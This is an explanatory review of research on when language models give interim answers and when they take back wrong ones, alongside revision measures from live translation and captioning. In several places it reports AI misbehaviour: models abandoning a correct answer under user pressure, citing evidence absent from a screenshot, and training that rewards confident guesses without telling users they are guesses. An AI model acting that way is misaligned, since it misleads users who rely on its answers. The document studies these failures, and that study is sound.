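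Self-doubt is a model's failure to revise its conclusion when the user changes a premise, even though the change is a good reason to revise. The opposite error is giving way to a user who merely objects. If the engineer tells the assistant halfway through that the database moved to another machine yesterday, she should check that the final diagnosis accounts for the move.

The study covers mathematics and programming, with one interruption per run. An agent that searches or runs programs might behave differently, because it can stop after a completed test instead of in the middle of an argument.

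### Measuring quality at several budgets

In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) proposed a single score for how quickly a model reaches good answers. They sampled several complete reasoning traces for each task, cut each trace at fixed token budgets, and had the model answer at each cutoff using only the reasoning up to that point. The budgets ran from 100 to 800 tokens in steps of 100 for trip planning, and from 200 to 1,600 tokens for AIME 2024 and GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. They scored trip plans by the share of constraints met, such as the number of days in each city, and marked the other answers right or wrong.

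The score, called the Anytime Index, is the area under the curve of quality against budget, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

Anytime Index = Σₜ ½(*Q*\*ₜ + *Q*\*ₜ₊₁)(*b*ₜ₊₁ − *b*ₜ) / ((*b*_last − *b*_first) · *Q*_max).

Here *b*ₜ is the budget at checkpoint *t*, *Q*\*ₜ is the best score at any checkpoint up to *t*, and *Q*_max is the highest score any compared method achieves. If two models end at the same accuracy, the one that reaches it sooner has the higher index.

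Using the best score so far hides drops in accuracy, which is a serious drawback for studying retraction. Suppose accuracy is 40%, 60% and 50% at budgets of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and *Q*_max is 80%. The formula replaces the final 50% with 60%, which gives an index of 0.69 instead of the 0.66 from the actual scores. But if the model is stopped at 300 tokens, the user gets answers that are 50% accurate, because the model has no way to identify which of its earlier answers were better.

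Accuracy did sometimes fall as the budget grew. With ordinary prompting, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 43.9% on AIME across all budgets but scored only 32.0% at the largest, so it must have done better at some smaller budget. Since the checkpoints came from the same traces, some runs must have had a correct answer and then lost it. The index for this case was 54.4 out of 100.

To improve the interim answers, Zhang and colleagues used the models' own reasoning as examples. They took a few sample tasks, generated 32 or 64 traces for each, and cut the traces at the same budgets. At every budget they chose two traces that differed greatly in quality and put both into the prompt, with their scores but without the answers. Because both traces had the same budget, the better one had to show better reasoning, not just more of it. The models needed no further training. The table gives the Anytime Index on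 a scale of 100, averaged over the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Good traces only | Good and bad traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 85.4 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.7 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8 | 48.0 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.7 | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.8 | 53.3 | 53.9 |

The pairs raised the average for every model, and for all but GPT-4o they did better than good traces alone. The index for trip planning rose for all seven models, with the largest gain for GPT-OSS-120B, from 45.9 to 78.3. But on AIME the index fell for two models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and stayed the same for a third. These results support the method more strongly for planning tasks, where a partial solution earns partial credit, than for problems with a single correct answer.

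### Training models to answer at any point

Developers can also train a model to give good interim answers. In standard reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes a complete trace and an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. Nothing in this procedure rewards a good answer halfway through. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, reward the answers at several budgets instead. If *P*ⱼ is the probability that the reasoning has to stop at budget *b*ⱼ, and *r*ⱼ is the average score of answers written from the trace up to that budget, the training maximises the expected value of

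Σⱼ *P*ⱼ · *r*ⱼ.

In their main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. For each problem the model wrote eight traces, and at every budget it wrote four short answers, which a program checked.

The intermediate scores also help identify which part of a trace was useful. Suppose the answers are wrong at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and right at 6,000 and 8,000, and all four budgets are equally likely. Each token gets credit for the rewards at later budgets, so the tokens between 4,000 and 6,000 get ½ and the last 2,000 get only ¼. Budget Relative Policy Optimization then subtracts an estimate of the reward the trace was already likely to get. Early in a trace, this estimate relies mostly on the average of the other traces for the same problem. Later, it relies more on the trace's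 own earlier scores. Reasoning that continues after the answer is right therefore gets little credit, and the traces became shorter.

Qi and colleagues train the writing of the answer separately from the reasoning, and this made a large difference. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy over 32 token budgets was 39.8% before training, 43.0% with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, and 46.0% with their method when it gave all budgets equal weight. A variant that rewarded the reasoning only at the full 8,000 tokens, but still trained the model to write answers from shortened traces, reached 44.9%. So nearly two-thirds of the improvement over GRPO came without rewarding the reasoning at smaller budgets.

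Interim answers improved without making final ones less accurate: at the full budget, accuracy was 50.7% with GRPO and 52.5% with the equal-weight version. Training took less than 10% longer. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across the budgets improved by up to about five percentage points, although the results at the full budget varied a lot during training.

The reward discourages some unjustified changes of answer. A model that is right at 4,000 tokens and wrong at 6,000 loses the reward at the later budget. But replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower the reward, and a confident wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know yet". The training therefore encourages the model to guess at every checkpoint and gives it no incentive to warn the user that the answer is a guess.

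## How often and why language models take back an answer

Reasoning models usually keep writing after they reach an answer. They often write phrases that suggest doubt, such as "wait, let me double-check", but in most cases they then repeat the same answer.

### How often reasoning models change an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted these changes in eight reasoning models, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the easier AMC contest, Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. The models attempted each contest problem several times, which gave 3,427 rollouts (complete attempts, including the reasoning trace) per model.

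Another language model then marked every line of each trace that stated an answer to the problem, right or wrong. Human checkers accepted about 94% of a sample of 426 marked answers. Kang and colleagues call the text between one answer and the next a reflection and distinguish five types.

| Earlier answer | Next answer | Effect of the reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Confirms a correct answer |
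| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirms a wrong answer |
| Wrong | Correct | Corrects an error |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Replaces one error with another |
| Correct | Wrong | Unjustified flip |

More than 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and the pattern held for every model and every set of problems. Corrections usually made up less than 2% of reflections.

These percentages do not show how often models fail to correct a wrong answer, because they include reflections on answers that were already correct. A model that solves a problem at once and then restates the answer five times adds five confirmations despite having nothing to correct. Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers is more informative, and the table does this for Qwen3-8B. The last column divides the rise in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong.

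| Problems | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Share of wrong first answers corrected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |

By this measure, the model corrected most of its early errors on the easiest problems and few on the hardest. The share for MATH-500 may be too high because some of the wrong "first answers" could be intermediate results that the marking model mislabeled as answers.

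Reflection after the first answer raised average accuracy over the five sets by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Magistral Small wrote about 9,500 tokens to reach its first answer and another 6,500 afterwards, and its accuracy rose from 82% to 85%. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, they saved 30% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

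Most of the models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times per rollout on MATH-500 and 3.7 times on the harder AIME 2025. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), by contrast, reports that words such as "wait" become more frequent as problems get harder. The two findings are compatible because harder problems need more reasoning before the first answer, and Kang and colleagues count only what comes after it.

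Language models appear to rarely change their answers without good reason in mathematics. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct interim answer, its final answer was wrong 1% to 4% of the time.

Correction may be much rarer outside mathematics. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots. When a model started with a wrong belief about the puzzle, it questioned that belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned it by the end in only 7.5%. In some attempts, the model worked out the correct solution and then returned to the wrong one, often citing evidence that was not in the screenshot.

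### Why training on reflection still helps

Models learn more from traces that contain a lot of reflection, which is puzzling if reflection so rarely changes the answer. To find out why, Kang and colleagues collected traces that stated the correct answer more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, cutting it after the first statement of an answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model write a final reply from each cut. They trimmed the six resulting training sets to 28 million tokens each, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest covered 3,405. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set.

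Training on the longest traces written by Qwen3-8B led to final accuracy about four points higher than training on the shortest, even though the longest traces covered half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with repeated rechecking show models several ways to solve the same problem, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

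The researchers also tried to teach correction directly. For each of 6,000 problems, they had one trace that fixed a mistake and one that only confirmed a correct answer, and they varied the training mix from all confirmations to all corrections. After a wrong answer, the chance that Llama's next answer was correct stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%, with no upward trend as the share of corrections rose. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect to the longer traces. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it added 7.7 points through better first answers and 0.1 through reflection.

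### What "wait" signals

The word "wait", the best-known sign of reconsideration in a trace, often introduces a confirmation. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-affirmation reflections" for passages that only affirm what the model has already written. In one of the paper's examples, a model counts the ways to shelve three mathematics books and five English books if each subject must stay together. It begins a check with "Wait", calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds "Yes, that's correct." The correct number is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, because the two blocks can stand in only two orders.

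Liu and colleagues found that models gave the first word of a self-affirming reflection a lower probability than the first word of other reflections, so the researchers blocked "wait" whenever its probability was below a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.9 shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output by 18.7% and lowered its average accuracy from 64.9% to 64.2%. For Qwen3-32B, output was 8.4% shorter and accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.9%. Some of the blocked checks were probably useful, since the same threshold lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.8% to 47.1%, though that contest has only 30 problems.

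*Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes two uses of "wait". A "rethink" comes before the probability of the answer jumps, and a "recall" comes after it, when the model is double-checking or restating its result. An overseer who searches a trace for "wait" will find both kinds.

Comparing models by how often they write the word is even less informative. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured its frequency in many models, including three with almost the same accuracy on MATH-500.

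| Model | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| REF-Qwen3-4B | 84.1% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 3.93 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | 84.9% | 12.68 |

Models differ in how often they take back an answer mainly because of their training data. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still almost never used the word. OLMo-3 started using it before reinforcement learning, in a training stage whose data included reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning then made it more frequent.

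Words like "wait" do carry some information about whether a solution contains an error. In another test, the researchers gave models partial solutions, some with an inserted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait", "actually" or a similar word appeared within two sentences. Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at distinguishing solutions with an error from those without, but it also made the model more likely to write such words in general.

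People, too, have long used self-correction for effect. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) connects chatbots' habits with epanorthosis, the classical name for returning to one's words to strengthen, soften or withdraw them. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian noted that pretending to reconsider makes a speech seem unprepared, and the speaker therefore less calculating to a judge. A chatbot's "actually, let me reconsider" could have the same effect on a reader even if the answer doesn't change. Boggia's measurements add little on this point, because Boggia counted phrases of the form "not X but Y", which is a matter of style, and used small samples.

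Boggia's further claim that no internal module fires on "wait" goes too far. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found features in a model's internal state that raise or lower the probability of the word. Many of these features also affected what the model did next, such as whether it started again, recalled a fact or double-checked. Even so, "wait" is weak evidence that the answer will change.

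Even a real change of approach is not a reliable sign of improvement. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shift of strategy in about 6.3% of over a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. These traces were usually less accurate than the others. The shifts may not have caused the errors, because a model may change strategy mostly on problems it is already failing. When the researchers prompted the models to reconsider when uncertainty was high, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points. The models were small and only briefly trained, and GPT-4o identified the shifts. Its labels agreed well with human labels in this study, but Kou and colleagues warn that using automated judges can reverse the trends found with human labels.

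A model can also change its answer internally, where someone who reads only its output would not see the change. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their internal states instead of in text. In 32% of cases, one answer led for at least three steps before another replaced it, and the models were more accurate in these cases than in the rest.

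### How often chat models retract a wrong fact

Yang and Jia studied models that answer directly, without a reasoning trace. They excluded reasoning models, which often retract answers but also explore alternatives redundantly, so the retraction rates Yang and Jia report do not apply to reasoning models.

The researchers asked models to name a person with a given profession who was born in a given city, or to name a child of a given parent. Models often get both kinds of question wrong. After a model answered, the researchers asked it separate verification questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to reject every wrong answer in the test. They then put the answer back after the original question and let the model continue. The resulting "continuation datasets" also include correct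 answers so that the researchers could detect needless retractions.

Yang and Jia score the results with two measures:

retraction recall = wrong answers retracted / all wrong answers

retraction precision = wrong answers retracted / all answers retracted

On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B had 601 wrong answers and 601 correct ones. It retracted 155 of the wrong answers, for a recall of 25.8%, and 17 of the correct ones. So 155 of its 172 retractions were of wrong answers, for a precision of 90.1%.

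| Model | Birthplace: recall | Birthplace: precision | Parents: recall | Parents: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The three small models retracted at most about 26% of the answers they had the knowledge to reject, but they were usually right when they did retract. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, retracted 53% of such answers on the birthplace questions and was about as often right when it did.

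The wording of the question also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B's recall was 46% when the question began "Can you name" and 6% when it ended "Just name one." A request for a short answer may leave less room for a correction.

### Momentary belief

A model might fail to retract a wrong answer because its internal state represents the answer as true while the model is writing it, or because the internal state represents the error but the model doesn't mention it. Yang and Jia tested these explanations with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state. They trained the probe to separate correct from incorrect answers to 2,400 questions from other quiz datasets, then applied it right after the model's answers in their own tests. They call the probe's score the model's momentary belief.

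The belief score was poor at separating the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Standard measures of uncertainty barely predicted retractions. Given one retracted and one unretracted answer, they ranked the retracted one as more uncertain in only 51% to 53% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A low belief score therefore means something different from hesitation between several answers.

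To test whether belief affects retraction, the researchers steered the models by altering their internal state as they wrote. They took the average difference between the states after correct and incorrect quiz answers, and added or subtracted it at the last token of the model's own answer. Steering towards disbelief made the models retract more than 70% of the time, and steering towards belief brought retractions close to zero. This is good evidence that the probed direction influences retraction. But steering towards disbelief also made the models less selective. Llama 3.1 8B's recall on the birthplace questions rose to 92.7%, while its precision fell to 51.6%, close to the 50% or so expected from retracting answers at random.

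The 20% success rate in their test on school mathematics also needs qualifying, because it is roughly the difference between two rates. Steering towards disbelief led to the correct final answer in 37.8% of cases, and steering towards belief did so in 17.6%.

Part of the effect depends on whether the model keeps writing. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after its answer in 74% of the birthplace cases. Steering towards disbelief reduced this to 0.2%, and the model added details such as the person's real birthplace, which could expose the error. Even without steering, adding the word "is" after the answer, which made the model continue the sentence, raised recall from 26% to 57% and lowered precision from 90% to 83%. On the questions about parents, the extra word made almost no difference.

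Steering also changed how the model represented the answer it had just given. For each later token, attention weights determine how much information the model draws from each earlier position, and value vectors supply that information. Yang and Jia copied either the weights or the value vectors from a steered run into an unsteered one. With "is" added, copying the value vectors reproduced the full effect on the birthplace questions for Llama 3.1 8B, but copying the weights had little effect.

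Finally, Yang and Jia fine-tuned the models to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". On new questions of the same kind, Llama 3.1 8B then retracted 508 wrong answers, up from 155, but also 142 correct ones, up from 17. Its recall rose to 84.5% and its precision fell to 78.2%. The belief score matched the facts more closely after training, so the model had learned more than a new phrase. Kang and colleagues' attempt to teach correction had a different result. One likely reason is that Yang and Jia's training data labelled which answers were wrong, whereas the mathematics traces used by Kang and colleagues only gave examples of mistakes being fixed.

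The belief score is reasonably named because it predicts and influences what the model does, but it doesn't capture all the information the model has about an answer. Yang and Jia also trained a separate probe on the model's own correct and incorrect answers, and it classified similar answers correctly 82% of the time. The model's internal state therefore contained evidence against many of the wrong answers, but the belief score didn't reflect this evidence. Yang and Jia then steered the model towards disbelief only when the second probe classified an answer as wrong, which gave 74% recall and 81% precision without fine-tuning.

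### Recovering from a drift off topic

Steering can also cause the error that a model then retracts. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. They then strengthened one irrelevant feature at every token.

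In one run, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while steering it by strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, with a stray reference to a law of optics. Overall, the model restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did this in less than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering contained a restart.

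The researchers found 26 features that behaved differently when an answer matched its question than when it belonged to another question. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while doing the same to randomly chosen features of similar strength did not reduce it. The 26 features therefore contribute to the restarts, but they don't form a simple error detector. About half were more active in off-topic text and the other half less active, and most restarts still happened without them.

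A further experiment suggests that the model finds the error mainly by reading its own text. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model with steering switched off. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. So the model can restart without sensing the interference directly.

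Instructions and training made restarts more common but no more successful. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of answers with a restart to 31.7%, and about half of those restarts still improved the answer. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also increased the number of attempts but not their success rate. The fine-tuning result comes from a single training recipe, and the steering continued while the models tried to recover. These rates are also a poor guide to how models handle factual errors, because drifting off topic is easier to see in the text than a wrong birthplace.

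### What a retraction requires

Suppose the assistant blames the database, reads a log that shows lost packets, and never withdraws its diagnosis. To find the reason, a developer could give the model the same log in a new conversation and ask whether the database is at fault. If the model still blames the database, it lacks the knowledge to retract and needs more evidence or a better understanding of the log.

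If the model answers correctly, it had the knowledge but did not use it in the original conversation. All the wrong answers in Yang and Jia's tests were of this kind. Their results suggest a failure of belief, since the model's internal state usually represented the wrong answer as true when the model could have withdrawn it. Stopping early makes this worse, because a model that ends its reply after "the database" never writes the details that might contradict its answer.

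The remaining possibility is that the model reaches the right conclusion but doesn't state it. The evidence for this comes mainly from conversations in which the user is mistaken. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a model under pressure from a user sometimes gave a wrong answer after its reasoning had reached the correct one, and in 84% of these cases the correct letter was still the most probable just before it answered. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that most models objected to a false statement less often when a user mentioned it while asking for study materials than when the user asked whether it was true.

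Neither study tested whether a model would withdraw its own mistake unprompted. The best available evidence on this comes from small chat models answering short factual questions. It suggests that they fail to retract wrong answers because they still treat those answers as true, rather than because they are unwilling to admit errors. A developer who wants such a model to retract more errors should therefore have it check each answer with a separate question, because a general instruction to admit mistakes won't help when the model treats its wrong answer as true.

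## Showing an answer before it is settled

Assistants often leave wrong answers uncorrected, so it matters when they first show an answer. Designers of live captions and spoken dialogue systems had to decide when to show output long before today's chatbots, because their systems have to respond while someone is still talking.

### Adding, revoking and committing

Incremental processing means producing output while the input is still arriving. David Schlangen and Gabriel Skantze, who study spoken dialogue, described it in 2009 as a set of operations on small units of output, such as words. A system can add a unit, revoke a unit it added earlier, or commit to a unit, meaning that it will not revoke that unit later. For example, when a caller says "forty", a speech recogniser may add "four" after the first syllable. After the second, it may revoke "four" and add "forty", which it commits to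 once the caller has moved on.

Output is monotonic if the system only adds to it, and non-monotonic if the system can also revoke parts of it. A translation system that speaks aloud has to be monotonic because it can't take back a word that listeners have heard, but one that shows captions on a screen can revise them.

A chatbot that streams its reply adds new text without changing what it has already shown, but a later sentence can still withdraw an earlier claim.

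### Erasure

Live translation makes the drawbacks of revision easy to see. In re-translation, the system translates the current sentence from scratch each time a new word arrives and replaces the old version on the screen. *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a German sentence about cancer drugs whose main verb, "verlangsamen" (to slow), comes last.

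| New German word | English on the screen | Words erased |
|---|---|---|
| Neue | New | – |
| Arzneimittel | New Medicines | 0 |
| könnten | New Medicines | 0 |
| Lungen- | New drugs may be lung | 1 |
| und | New drugs could be lung and | 3 |
| Eierstockkrebs | New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer | 4 |
| verlangsamen | New drugs may slow lung and ovarian cancer | 5 |

The last column shows the erasure, a name that comes from Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2019), in *Re-translation Strategies for Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation*. It is the number of words that the system has to delete from the end of the old version to produce the new one:

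erasure = words in the old version − words at the start that both versions share.

Normalized erasure is the total erasure divided by the number of words in the final version. In the table it is 13/8, so the system deleted about 1.63 words for each word in the final version.

Suppose an assistant displays "The outage began in the database server" and then replaces it with "The outage began in the network". The old version has seven words and shares its first five with the new one, so the erasure is 2. The new version has six words, so the normalized erasure is 2/6, or 0.33.

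Erasure measures how much displayed text is removed, not how much the meaning changes. Changing "The fault is probably in the database" to "The fault is in the database" erases four words but keeps the same diagnosis, while changing "The database is at fault" to "The database is not at fault" reverses the diagnosis and erases only two. If the assistant leaves its first diagnosis on the screen and writes a correction underneath, the erasure is zero. To apply the measure to a chatbot, researchers would have to compare its successive answers instead of its raw text.

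One measure that researchers in incremental speech recognition use is edit overhead, the share of all edits that were unnecessary. In the outage example, the assistant added seven words, deleted two and added one, which makes ten edits. Writing the final version directly would have taken six, so four of the ten were unnecessary and the edit overhead is 40%.

Correction time is the time between a system's first output for some part of the answer and its last change to that part. If "database server" appeared after one minute and "network" replaced it after five, the correction time is four minutes. This matters more to the engineer than the number of words deleted, because she needs only a few seconds to begin restarting the database.

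Arivazhagan and colleagues take the pessimistic view that a word is useless while it may still change, so they count it as delivered only when it and everything before it have stopped changing. In the German example, "slow" and the four words after it all count as arriving with the last German word, although "lung" had been on the screen since the fourth German word. This rule is reasonable for someone who can't tell which words will change, but it is too strict for an engineer with ten minutes to act, who can use an interim diagnosis if she knows how reliable such diagnoses are.

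### Steadier output and what it costs

The last few words of a live translation are the most likely to change, because they depend most on input that hasn't arrived. One remedy is to hide the last *k* words until the sentence is complete. If an assistant did this with *k* = 2, the engineer would see only "The outage began in the" until the assistant had finished checking. The assistant would have nothing to delete, but the engineer would have to wait for the two words that give the diagnosis.

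Another remedy, biased search, makes the system favour its previous output. A translation model chooses each word from a set of probabilities. If *p*(*w*) is the model's probability for the word *w*, biased search replaces it with

*p*′(*w*) = (1 − β) · *p*(*w*) + β if *w* stood in the same place in the previous version,

*p*′(*w*) = (1 − β) · *p*(*w*) for every other word.

Suppose β is 0.2, the previous version had "database", and the model now gives "network" 50% and "database" 40%. The biased scores are 0.40 for "network" and 0.52 for "database", so "database" stays. If the model gives "network" 70% and "database" 20%, the scores are 0.56 and 0.36, and the word changes. The new word replaces the old one only if its probability is higher by more than β/(1 − β), which is 25 percentage points here. The bias stops once the new version differs from the old one, so the rest of the sentence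 can change to fit the new word.

This calculation assumes that the system picks one word at a time. Arivazhagan and colleagues used beam search, which compares several partial sentences at once and can still make changes when β is higher. They tested both remedies on live translation of English TED talks into German. In the table, BLEU measures how closely the final text matches a human translation, from 0 to 100. Lag is the average time between a word being spoken and its translation no longer changing.

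| Method | BLEU | Lag (seconds) | Normalized erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-translation | 20.40 | 4.13 | 2.11 |
| Bias (β = 0.5) | 20.03 | 3.00 | 0.72 |
| Withholding ten words | 20.40 | 5.98 | 0.53 |
| Bias (β = 0.5) and withholding five words | 20.17 | 4.11 | 0.12 |

Withholding alone added almost two seconds of lag but left the final translation as good as before. Bias made the translation slightly worse but reduced the lag, because words stopped changing sooner. Together, the two remedies cut erasure by 94%, barely changed the lag, and lowered translation quality by about a quarter of a BLEU point. With the same settings, erasure fell to 0.11 or less in six other languages, and the largest loss in quality was 0.72 BLEU points.

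Bias towards earlier words would be riskier in an assistant, because it favours them for coming first, even if the evidence for them was poor. This does little harm when the choice is between "may" and "could", but in a diagnosis it would keep "database" on the screen after the logs had begun to point to the network.

Long recordings need a third remedy, because the system can't keep re-translating everything from the beginning. *ReSCUE* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) translates sign language from continuous video and commits to one sentence at a time. Every half second, it re-translates the video in its buffer, using both bias and withholding. When a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark appears in the visible text, it makes that sentence final, discards the matching video and starts the next sentence.

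Without commitment, the system treats the whole recording as a single growing sentence. On a set of long story videos, removing commitment reduced BLEU from 23.64 to 7.91 and raised normalized erasure from 0.15 to 1.01. Average lag, measured with a correction for overlong translations, rose from 2.7 to 10.4 seconds.

Withholding words increased the lag more here than with the TED talks. On single sentences, hiding the last six tokens raised the lag from 0.7 to 2.4 seconds, although BLEU improved from 23.32 to 24.72. Ren and colleagues suggest that withholding can improve accuracy when the system also uses bias, because the bias favours only words that were visible, so a hidden mistake doesn't carry over into the next version.

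Committing to a translation too early causes errors that the system can't repair. In one case, the system mistook the beginning of a surname starting with O for "OK", predicted a full stop and committed. It then discarded video that it still needed, so it began the next sentence partway through what the signer was saying. Committing too late can lose a correct translation. The system once translated the phrase "basic position" correctly, but the phrase disappeared in a re-translation before the system committed.

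An assistant needs a weaker kind of commitment, which new evidence can still overturn.

In a small user study, people answered sooner with the faster captions but were correct less often. Hearing volunteers watched long signed videos and answered a multiple-choice question as soon as they had enough information. With ReSCUE, they took 18.7 seconds on average and were correct 78.6% of the time. With Uni-Sign, which translates only complete sentences, they took 20.5 seconds and were correct 83.9% of the time. Uni-Sign also received the true sentence boundaries, which it would not have in normal use.

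In a separate conversation task, participants rated ReSCUE's translation quality 4.3 out of 5 and Uni-Sign's 3.5. People can therefore prefer a system that leaves them less informed, at least when the ratings and the test of understanding come from different tasks.

### A few revisions or none

A captioning system could avoid revisions by waiting until it was ready to commit to each word. In 2020, Arivazhagan and colleagues compared re-translation with streaming systems that work this way, using news translation from German into English and from English into French. The researchers considered only re-translation settings with a normalized erasure below 0.2, or fewer than one deleted word for every five in the final text.

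At the same delay, re-translation was clearly more accurate than a system trained to stay a fixed number of words behind, and it matched or beat a more advanced system that learns when to wait. Even with no revisions, re-translation was almost as accurate as the advanced system. Being able to revise therefore helps, but a system rarely needs to do it.

Much of this success came from training on incomplete sentences, and results were much worse without it. Half of the training examples were cut short, with the German and the English shortened in proportion, which should teach the model to translate only the part it has received. Training on incomplete evidence might similarly help an assistant, if it learned to state only what that evidence supports.

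### Answering at the end or in parts

Someone reading captions can usually only wait for the next version, but an assistant's user may know something that would help, which is another reason for assistants to show their work early. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What the user sees first | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Think, then answer | The finished answer | The user finds out only at the end |
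| Interleaved answers | A conclusion about one part of the problem | Later parts may build on the error |
| Plan first | The steps the assistant intends to take | The user can object before most of the work |
| Tiny model first | The opening words of the answer | A larger model has to repair the sentence |

When a model reasons before it answers, its revisions stay in the reasoning trace and out of the answer, but the user has no provisional answer to correct while waiting.

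In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models to alternate between private thinking and public partial answers. For example, in a logic puzzle where each islander either always lies or always tells the truth, the model announces each islander's type as soon as it has worked it out. The training rewarded the correct format and a correct final answer, and one version also rewarded correct partial answers. The researchers tested the models on five sets of problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and science questions.

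| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Where the first answer begins (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, then answer | 42.0% | 70.3% | 90% of the way through |
| Interleaved | 41.6% | 70.4% | 17% |
| Interleaved, with rewards for partial answers | 50.1% | 74.3% | 16% |

The last column gives a position in the model's response, not a time in seconds. Interleaving alone made the first answer appear much earlier and left accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy improved when the training also rewarded correct partial answers.

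That reward worked only when Xie and colleagues limited it to cases where the final answer was also correct, the format was valid and the model's accuracy in training wasn't falling. When they gave it unconditionally, the smaller model's accuracy dropped to 39.2%, perhaps because it focused on the individual steps at the expense of the final answer.

The timing of partial answers also affected accuracy. In a further test, the smaller model scored 44.9% on four of the problem sets when it stated partial conclusions as it reasoned, but 33.1% when it listed them only after it had finished. Giving partial answers during reasoning therefore seems to help the model as well as the reader.

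The design has no way to withdraw partial answers, which Xie and colleagues define as "finalized conclusions". In one failed attempt to sum a polynomial's coefficients, the model expanded a bracket incorrectly, presented the result as a partial answer and built on it. It then also added up its own coefficients incorrectly, and gave −4 instead of −2. Xie and colleagues point out that a user could have spotted the wrong expansion early. But she would have had to expand the bracket herself, which is part of the work she wanted the model to do.

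Partial answers can also clutter a reply. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to compare responses to 126 problems that every version had solved. It chose think-then-answer over plain interleaving, 53.4% to 46.7%. With the extra reward, interleaving won 51.4% to 48.6%. A language model is a poor substitute for human readers, but these results give no reason to assume that readers would always welcome earlier answers.

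### Showing a plan first

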